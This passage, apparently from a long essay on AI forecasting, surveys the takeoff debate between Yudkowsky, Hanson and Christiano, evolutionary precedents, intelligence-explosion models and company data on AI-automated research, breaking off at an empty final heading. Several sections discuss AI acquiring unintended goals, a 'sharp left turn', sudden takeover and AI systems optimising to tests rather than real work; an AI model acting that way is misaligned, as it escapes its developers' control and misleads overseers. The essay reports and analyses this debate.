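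Yudkowsky's argument from the brain's energy use is more precise. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain and left more energy for other organs. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concluded that some improvements in how they worked must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. He thought most of the difference from chimpanzees came from these improvements rather than from size, because natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly.

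Another argument uses the mathematics of how genes spread. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about this many generations to do so:

2 ln(N) / s

A mutation that gives a 3 per cent reproductive advantage in a population of 500,000 has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes about 875 generations. If each new improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, most of the later ones would have disappeared by chance, and progress would have stalled.

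Yudkowsky accepted that competition among our ancestors probably depended more and more on brains. Stronger selection for intelligence could explain why progress seemed to speed up, so the fossils don't show that intelligence became easier to improve. He claimed only that it didn't become much harder to improve.

Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a pace that didn't depend on how intelligent they were, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve at a pace that depended on its own intelligence. Yudkowsky therefore expected such an AI either to get stuck early, because its improvements were too small to matter, or to improve faster and faster. He saw no reason why improvement should become sharply harder just above the human level. But the fossil record stops at that level, so this claim depends on his general view that human minds are badly designed for science and computing.

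### Brains or culture

Hanson thought the human advantage came mainly from culture, which lets people share what they know and build on it. For example, no one person worked out how to reach the Moon. If he is right, the precedent shows how much a species gains when it starts to accumulate knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of a better brain.

A slightly better brain could have led to a much richer culture, because skills last much longer when they are copied slightly more reliably. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how reliably skills pass from one individual to the next. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for ten rounds of copying on average. At 95 per cent, it lasts for twenty.

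Yudkowsky considered this kind of explanation in 2013 and agreed that the more credit we give to population and writing, the less we can give to the brain. Learning to accumulate knowledge might also be a threshold that a species crosses only once. A thousand individuals who pass on 1 per cent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but passing on 99 per cent might not bring another gain of that size.

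One of his two main answers was that chimpanzees would probably still never understand linear algebra, even if they could somehow transfer their skills directly to each other. The other was that people may be only just over the threshold, since they can't copy a skill perfectly or make a thousand copies of Einstein, while AI systems might be able to do both.

This is the problem that Crafts found in explanations of England's lead, because there are two proposed causes and only one case. Humans have both a better brain and a richer culture than any other species. If each is useful mainly because of the other, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them. For AI, the important question is how much a still better brain would achieve with human culture already available, which nobody has observed. Language models learn from human writing, so they begin with much of the culture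 that our ancestors had to build.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a model can leave out. Yudkowsky thought that if the number of minds mattered most, ten chimpanzees should be able to replace a human thinker. Hanson replied that his model of copied human minds left out larger, faster and better-designed ones because a model usually has to leave out something important, not because he thought they were negligible.

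Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement over whether improvements would spread between AI projects is easier to test. Yudkowsky thought improvements to an AI might stay within one project, just as our ancestors' useful genes never reached chimpanzees. Hanson expected AI developers to trade and copy improvements, as countries do with inventions.

### What natural selection favoured

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano later replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. In 2018 he argued that natural selection had favoured chimpanzees that were good at living as chimpanzees, not those that were good at science or technology, and that the two required only some of the same abilities. A few simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but there had been little selection pressure for those changes earlier.

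AI developers, however, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano expected that if a simple change would make a system much more useful, they would find it early, while the system was still weak in other ways. He therefore expected usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

Ngo thought this plausible but far from convincing. He gave even odds that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and only a 30 per cent chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. Researchers, for example, neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Developers may also train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that more useful abilities follow, which is closer to how natural selection produced scientists.

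In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered that the jump is evidence about minds, regardless of what natural selection favoured. The brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to design a nuclear power plant. So a fairly small change to an ape's brain can make it capable in many fields at once, and AI developers might also find such a change late.

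Christiano had made the more general point that the more plausible his explanation is, the less we can learn from the jump. Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance to the theory that intelligence naturally comes in jumps, and that this theory, if true, made the human jump certain. If progress in intelligence is naturally smooth, the jump could still have happened because natural selection favoured other things. If the chance of a jump under smooth progress is 50 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the 30 per cent rises to 46 per cent. If that chance is 5 per cent, the ratio is 20 and the 30 per cent rises to 90 per cent. Much of the disagreement is about how likely the jump would have been under smooth progress. Yudkowsky replied that explanations for setting aside inconvenient evidence often aren't very probable in the first place.

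### Predictions and results

| | Main explanation of the human jump | What to expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A better brain design | One project may pull far ahead, after fairly normal economic growth |
| Hanson | Accumulated culture | Many systems improve together and the whole economy speeds up |
| Christiano | Natural selection was not aiming at technology | Weaker systems transform the economy before the most powerful ones exist |

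Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought growth would probably stay near 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly killed everyone. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker systems from having a large effect on the world economy.

Neither a four-year doubling nor a sudden takeover has happened, so the main disagreement remains open. Language models have become useful to many people without matching human ability at every task. This fits Christiano's view of weak AI better than it fits the example of chimpanzees, which are almost useless for intellectual work. But Yudkowsky had allowed that such systems might exist for a few years before the break he still expects, and had already discussed GPT-3 as one of them.

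In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed about that could be tested sooner. The clearest disagreement they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

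The likelihood ratio was 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had written in advance that an AI gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he thought the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, or with whether progress is smooth in heavily funded fields, since little money had gone into proving theorems by computer.

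The contest was also a poor test of new abilities. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than some that AI could already solve, while no system solved the sixth, which was exceptionally hard. It also mentions a third company, Harmonic, whose system solved the same five. Three developers reached the same level at about the same time, which slightly supports Hanson's view that no project gets far ahead, though leads might grow once AI systems do most of the research.

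### Why observers always find intelligence in their past

People also argue that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. But however rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it did, so we can't infer much from Earth's case about how likely intelligence was to evolve.

Suppose that on the "easy" theory intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten, and on the "hard" theory on one in a billion. A visitor who chose a suitable planet at random and found intelligent life there would have strong evidence for the easy theory, with a likelihood ratio of 100 million. But anyone who evolved on a planet will find that intelligence evolved there, whichever theory is true. The probability of that observation is 1 on both theories, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation favours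 neither.

This calculation assumes a universe large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere under either theory. If there were only 1,000 suitable planets, the hard theory would give about a one-in-a-million chance that any observers existed, so their existence would be strong evidence against that theory. With a trillion trillion planets, observers are practically certain under both theories.

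Some philosophers reject the calculation even for a large universe because they accept the self-indication assumption, under which a person's own existence favours theories that predict more observers. The easy theory predicts 100 million times as many inhabited planets, which brings the ratio back to 100 million. Awkwardly, people could also use the assumption to become almost certain that the universe is enormous without looking at the sky. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found that the strength of the argument from evolution to AI depends partly on this unresolved dispute.

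### Hard steps

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the date at which intelligence appeared on Earth is evidence of how long it typically takes to evolve. The Sun should last about 10 billion years, and intelligent life appeared after about 4.5 billion. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early. It didn't, so Carter concluded that the typical time is much longer, and that on most suitable planets the star dies before intelligence evolves. On the few planets where intelligence does evolve, it tends to appear fairly late.

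He supposed that evolution has to pass through *n* hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the planet has. If step *i* happens at a low average rate *r*ᵢ, the chance of completing all of them in order by time *t* is approximately:

r₁r₂…rₙ × tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the planets that finish before their deadline, *T*. The share of them that finish by time *t* is:

(t/T)ⁿ

Because the rates cancel out, the timing on lucky planets depends on the number of hard steps but not on how hard each one is. On average, the *n* steps divide the available time into *n* + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time remaining after the final step.

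Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers. Suppose one lock takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open and another takes from 0 to 20, with every time in each range equally likely. Few people will open both within two hours. The chance of opening the first lock after 1.5 to 1.6 hours of work and the second after 0.4 to 0.5 hours is one in 400,000, and it is the same if the two times are swapped. Someone who saw only the people who opened both locks within two hours couldn't tell from their times which lock was ten times harder.

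With 10 billion years available and about half left, the formula gives one hard step, and Carter at first thought there were one or at most two. But scientists now expect the Earth to become too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years. If the total is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion remain, *n* + 1 is about 5.5, so there would be four or five steps. In a 2008 paper, Carter suggested five or six.

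This model leaves Yudkowsky's main argument largely intact, because it puts the hard steps far in the past. Five hard steps in 5.5 billion years should be almost a billion years apart on average. The chance that a particular hard step took 5 million years or less, roughly the time from ape-like ancestors to people, is about 0.5 per cent. For 50 million years, roughly the time from mouse-like ancestors, it is about 4.5 per cent. The origin of life and the first complex cells are more plausible candidates for hard steps.

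The model assumes that each evolutionary step remained possible for as long as the planet lasted. If our ancestors instead had only one brief opportunity, perhaps because of an unusual change in climate, the last step could have been quick even though it was very unlikely, so its short duration would not be evidence that it was easy.

A step that was hard for evolution also may not be hard for an engineer. Natural selection has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times because a half-finished wheel is useless, but people can plan a whole wheel before they build it. Yudkowsky thought that if an early hard step were hard for engineers too, many different AI systems would probably get stuck at the same point below the level of a mouse. Current systems are difficult to place on a scale of animal intelligence because they can solve olympiad problems but learned to do so differently from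 any animal.

### Clever animals on other branches

Shulman and Bostrom also looked at convergent evolution, in which similar abilities evolve separately in different lineages. Humans could not exist as observers unless intelligence had evolved among their own ancestors, but it did not also have to evolve in crows or octopuses. Evidence from these animals is therefore largely free of the selection effect. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain.

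Suppose, for illustration, that biologists compare ten other branches that began with simple nervous systems and find good problem-solvers on two. If each branch had a 20 per cent chance of producing them, the chance of exactly two is 30 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it is about 0.0045 per cent. The result is therefore nearly 7,000 times as likely under the theory that good problem-solvers evolve more easily. Biologists could count the branches differently, but two independent successes would still be hard to explain if the chance on each branch were very low.

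This evidence covers only part of the path to human intelligence. It doesn't reveal any hard step before the common ancestor, since all the branches inherited the result. It also reveals little about the last part of the path, on which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree, because no crow or octopus has developed science.

Yudkowsky argued that if each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with us, just as there are many poisonous species and none that is far ahead. The lack of rivals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Neanderthals and several other kinds of human lived at the same time as our species and then died out, perhaps partly because of it. Their extinction shows that a leading species may remove its nearest competitors, but since they were close relatives, it doesn't show how easily a different branch could have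 caught up.

### Whether there were any hard steps

Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025) made a broader argument of this kind in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Biologists have often called a step hard because it seems to have happened only once. Mills and his co-authors suggest that an innovation may instead have evolved several times on branches that died out and left no trace. Or the first organisms to develop it may have changed the environment or taken the available niches, so that no others could follow. In either case, a step that looks unique in the record might not have been improbable.

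They also challenge Carter's assumption that the pace of evolution has nothing to do with the life of the planet. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen, and for most of the Earth's history there was too little. If conditions for complex life existed only in the last 600 million years or so, the previous 4 billion years are almost no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve. On this view, humans appeared soon after the Earth became suitable for them, rather than early or late.

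If oxygen levels set the pace of evolution on Earth, the long delay before intelligence appeared is no longer a reason to think that intelligence is extremely rare, but this isn't direct evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Oxygen could have set the pace even if one later step was also very unlikely. To find out whether there was such a step, biologists would need evidence of innovations that evolved more than once, or astronomers would need to find signs of complex life on other planets. Under either explanation, most of the delay came before animals with sophisticated brains existed, which matters for forecasting AI.

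### A precedent for what AI systems want

Some people use human evolution as a precedent for an AI's goals as well as its abilities. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare natural selection to the training of an AI. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but people care about other things too. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to nourishing food, and people now make sweeteners with no calories. They also use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to acquire similarly unintended desires from its training, and to act on them once it is powerful enough to have new options.

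Human evolution shows that a process which selects for a target can produce a mind that doesn't pursue it. But we can't infer from this one example how often that happens, and AI training may differ from evolution in ways that matter.

Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that human evolution gives no reason to expect one. Pope pointed out that natural selection shapes the genes that build a brain, and the brain then learns from experience throughout a lifetime. When the animal dies, nearly everything it has learned disappears, and its offspring begin again. Culture allowed each generation to keep much of what earlier ones had learned, so abilities were bound to rise suddenly.

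Developers don't usually train AI this way. They adjust one network through a very large number of small steps, and each step keeps most of what the network learned before. Pope concluded that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate, and that the human jump is therefore a very bad guide to it. His argument supports Hanson's explanation of the human jump but counts against using it to forecast AI progress. AI systems do waste some learning in a similar way, because a language model can pick up something useful during a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. A system that kept and shared such lessons might make a similar but smaller gain.

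Pope's 2023 argument is about abilities, but he had argued in an earlier post that the same difference affects goals. Genes can't specify an adult's desires in detail. They build a brain with some basic drives, and the desires then develop through experience that natural selection doesn't control. AI developers can directly adjust the network that produces the behaviour, test it and retrain it. That gives them much more control than natural selection had over people.

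However, more control doesn't guarantee that an AI will have the goal its developers intend. An AI that wants what its developers want and one that only wants their approval might behave identically in training, so adjusting their behaviour would not favour one over the other. Yudkowsky and Soares's concern could be valid even if evolution were a poor comparison. Developers can also gather evidence that students of human evolution cannot, by training many systems in different ways and observing which goals each seems to pursue.

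## What AI forecasts use in place of precedents

Nobody has seen AI systems take over AI research, so forecasters have no past case to extrapolate from. But people can already measure things that such a change would depend on, such as how fast AI software improves, how fast AI companies hire, and how much of the research AI now does. Many forecasters combine these measurements in a model of research. They have to assume that what held while people did the research will still hold when machines do it, an assumption they could have tested against a precedent.

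### Research that speeds itself up

The usual model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If *A* is the level of AI technology and *R* is the amount of research effort, technology improves at the rate:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant. The power λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The power β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces. AI researchers have already used up some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from their training data, which they can do only once.

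While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does it, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate *g* is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and it changes at the rate:

dg/dt = (λ − β) · g²

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Suppose technology at first doubles every year, so *g* is ln 2, or 0.693. If λ − β is 0.2, technology reaches infinity after 1/(0.2 × 0.693), or 7.2 years. If λ − β is −0.2, the growth rate halves over the same 7.2 years, so technology then takes about two years to double.

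This is the hyperbolic curve that Kremer and Roodman fitted to world history, with λ − β in place of *B*. A forecaster of AI can at least estimate λ − β from recent research instead of from population figures for 5000 BC. But the explosive and fading cases look much alike at first. After one year, technology has grown 2.1-fold in the explosive case and 1.9-fold in the fading one. The difference is obvious later, as a 32-fold improvement takes 3.6 years in the explosive case and 7.2 in the fading one.

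### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which has to be above 1. Here *r* is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depended on a similar number.

If technology has been improving at a steady rate, *r* is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives an *r* of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

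Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. Two come from the research group Forethought, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, covers several areas of AI.

| Estimate | Software studied | Central value of *r* | Range |
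|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

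The central values lean toward an explosion, but most of the ranges extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill conclude that a software explosion is hard to rule out and that the data on research inputs and outputs are very poor.

Even the growth rate of efficiency is uncertain by a factor of more than ten. Tadepalli's main figure comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which implies that the computing needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Tadepalli also uses a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the model's scale. The remaining factor of 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year, would help at any scale. Dividing the 9 per cent rate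 by the growth in staff gives an *r* of about 0.1, while the price data alone give about 1.4.

The relevant figure depends on why the gains were tied to scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useful only to a company that also has more computing power. If its supply of chips stopped growing, its AI would stop improving, however clever its researchers were. But they also suggest that companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build them. With a fixed supply of chips, companies might have looked for different algorithms and found them.

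Forecasters can't tell from the past record whether a software explosion would happen, because computing power grew quickly throughout that record and a software explosion, by definition, happens without that growth. They are therefore using past measurements to predict what would happen under different conditions.

They also have to guess how far software could improve before reaching a limit. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the Forethought researchers said they had interviewed people about how large the remaining gains might be and then asked others to review the results. He agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in their simulations.

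### Whether chips or people would hold research back

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments, for example by choosing them better. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, thought can replace experiments well enough for research to keep speeding up, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits useful research effort.

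Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Here σ is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. It should be high if the company can easily replace people with chips. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

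They then tried a model in which the number of experiments close to the size of the best current systems is what matters. Using the same 27 observations, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a value below zero, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-sized experiment became more expensive because the leading models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies bought far more computing per employee, which could mean either that chips were replacing people or that each researcher needed more chips to do the same job.

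Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs only 10 per cent. The two sources may define research differently, but the assumption is uncertain enough to leave both values of σ in doubt. The 27 observations are also not independent, because all four companies were part of the same boom.

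Tadepalli leaves experiments out and asks whether people would hold research back. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and divides research into tasks that AI either can or can't do. If it can do a share α of them, and *L* is what people could produce without it, then research output can't exceed:

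L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited computing raises output at most about sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold. An explosion therefore requires AI to become cheaper to run on the tasks it can do and to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

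Tadepalli used METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines the horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the research work that people still have to do. By this measure, AI is taking over tasks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. The case for an explosion is weaker on efficiency, where the ratio is 1.07.

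Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both requirements held in 49 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the distributions chosen for the inputs and on a model that omits the shortage of experiments. In the model, better-than-human judgement about what to try next counts only as a gain in efficiency, and AI never takes over the last of the work.

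The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency growth, compared with none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing the exact growth rate of the time horizon, one of the most closely watched trends in AI, would remove almost none of the uncertainty.

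### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Tadepalli's result concerns where AI research would eventually lead. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI systems already improve research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They concluded that this feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In past data, doubling the computing used in training added about 4.5 points. They assumed that doubling the efficiency of the software would add just as much, which may be wrong if efficiency gains depend on the scale of the model. They also assumed that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. For this process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points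 would have to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual increase in productivity per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with its later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies from the time of the earlier model did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high, but even a fourfold rise would be an increase of only about 9 per cent a point. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

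But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the recent figure may be higher. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 3 per cent and each of the last eight by 15 per cent, the total would still be about fourfold, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be increasing, but they have almost no direct evidence of its current size. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

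A temporary acceleration is also possible. If AI can improve only some parts of the software, the other parts will eventually limit overall progress, just as weaving limited the gains from faster spinning. Some parts can also improve only so far. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

In another loop, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They expect this loop to be slower, and people can interrupt it. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

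### What AI companies report about their own research

The companies that build AI have the best evidence about the loop, and they have begun to publish some of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it also gives some of the figures in the next table. OpenAI has published a chart of what its researchers spend on coding agents, which the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog (Willison, 2026).

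| Measure | Reported change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More lines of code need not mean better AI |
| How often Claude makes a better research decision than a person | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 | It doesn't show how much faster better decisions make research |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI gave no starting share, and this is a cost, not a result |
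| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | From near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | Also a cost, which may rise faster than the benefit |

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated the share of its research that AI does. It divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had taken over each. By this count, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings for particular tasks.

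Under Tadepalli's formula, research output would rise at most 2.2-fold if AI did 26 per cent of the tasks with unlimited speed and people did the rest unaided. The formula doesn't quite fit this case, because people supervise the work that Claude leads and get help from Claude with the work they lead themselves. But it shows why a company can hand over a quarter of its research without a similar change in its rate of progress. It also implies that the limit on output rises steeply as AI's share of the tasks approaches 100 per cent.

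Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR estimated between 1.4 and 2 times. People who choose to use a tool every day may not be good judges of how slow they would be without it. A randomized comparison would be better, but companies would have to withhold their best models from some of their researchers.

An independent test by METR had less impressive results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made 82 improvements, which together made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, though it stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It gave six AI models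 up to $10,000 each to continue from a recent record, and they made only small contributions.

The models started from code that skilled people had already improved many times, so the test may underestimate what they could do with a newer problem. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only so high. It quickly clears the lower branches, then contributes little until someone builds a taller robot. On this account, a burst of progress after a new model comes out is weak evidence that the pace will last. A forecaster would need to know how many improvements each better model can find, and how many of those help in building the next model.

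### Extending a trend

A simpler substitute for precedents is to extrapolate recent progress. METR's time horizon is the most popular measure for this. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days when measured from 2023, and every 89 days when measured from 2024. The choice of starting date makes a large difference to the forecast. Extending the horizon from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a month requires about 4.4 doublings, which would take 2.4 years at the slowest rate and 1.1 years at the fastest.

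The 95 per cent range for the 196-day figure is 162 to 223 days, and for the 131-day figure it is 107 to 161 days. These ranges don't overlap even though the two fits share much of their data, so it is unlikely that one steady rate describes the whole period. The faster rate since 2023 could be due to AI beginning to speed up its own development, or to companies spending more or finding better ways to train their models. It could also be a single step to a new rate or the start of continuous acceleration, as in the dispute over world economic growth.

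A year of data would barely distinguish an explosion from a slowdown. Suppose the horizon followed the feedback equation above, starting from a doubling time of 131 days. After one year it would have grown 11.5-fold if λ − β were 0.2 (an explosion) and 5.1-fold if it were −0.2 (a slowdown). But METR's margin of error allows anything from 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold growth in a year even if the trend is steady. After two years the two cases would be easy to tell apart, at about 1,600-fold and 17-fold, but the explosive curve would reach infinity only seven months later.

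A trend also depends on conditions that may not last. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons, and more computing for the rest. If the supply of computing stopped growing and nothing else changed, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days. The fitted line does not reflect this possibility, because the record includes no period when computing stopped growing.

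Extrapolation has had at least one clear success in AI. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) treat this as an exception, because most earlier AI forecasts had done poorly. They suggest that the chess forecast worked because its target was so specific. People and programs can be rated on the same chess scale, but most other forecasters were trying to date the arrival of general machine intelligence, which nobody knew how to measure.

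The chess forecast was also fairly easy, because it extended a 30-year record by two years and required only that the trend continue. Moore's law had a different advantage, which was that the semiconductor industry adopted it as an official plan and worked to meet it. To forecast a Singularity from a trend, a forecaster has to choose a point at which the trend itself will change, such as when AI can do a month of research without help. Extending the trend shows roughly when AI might reach that point, but choosing the point requires a theory of what would happen next.

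### Better at research or better at everything

Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might not produce a Singularity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI systems could therefore improve each other faster and faster at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while their effect elsewhere grew slowly.

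In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems in a closed data centre could judge their progress only by tests, so they would get better at the tests but not necessarily at the work the tests are meant to measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular programming test.

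Reed's main argument is that AI has less opportunity to practice most jobs than it has to practice programming. The internet contains a full record of programming, because the text of a program is the work. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the work. Reed compares learning such a job from text to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. A chess program can make up for the missing games by playing against itself, but Reed argues that nobody can simulate whether customers will like a new product, because the answer doesn't exist until they can buy it.

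One reply is that AI researchers might invent a system that learns a new job from very little experience, as people do. Cunningham and colleagues mention this as a way for narrow progress to become broad. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test them on.

Reed admits that part of this argument is a guess. The argument is strongest against an entirely secret explosion. Companies already sell AI to people in many occupations and could learn from how those customers use it. This would slow progress to the pace at which customers adopt AI, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect of a normal technology. But progress could still speed up, because better systems would attract more customers and so provide more experience to learn from.

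### Forecasts and their record

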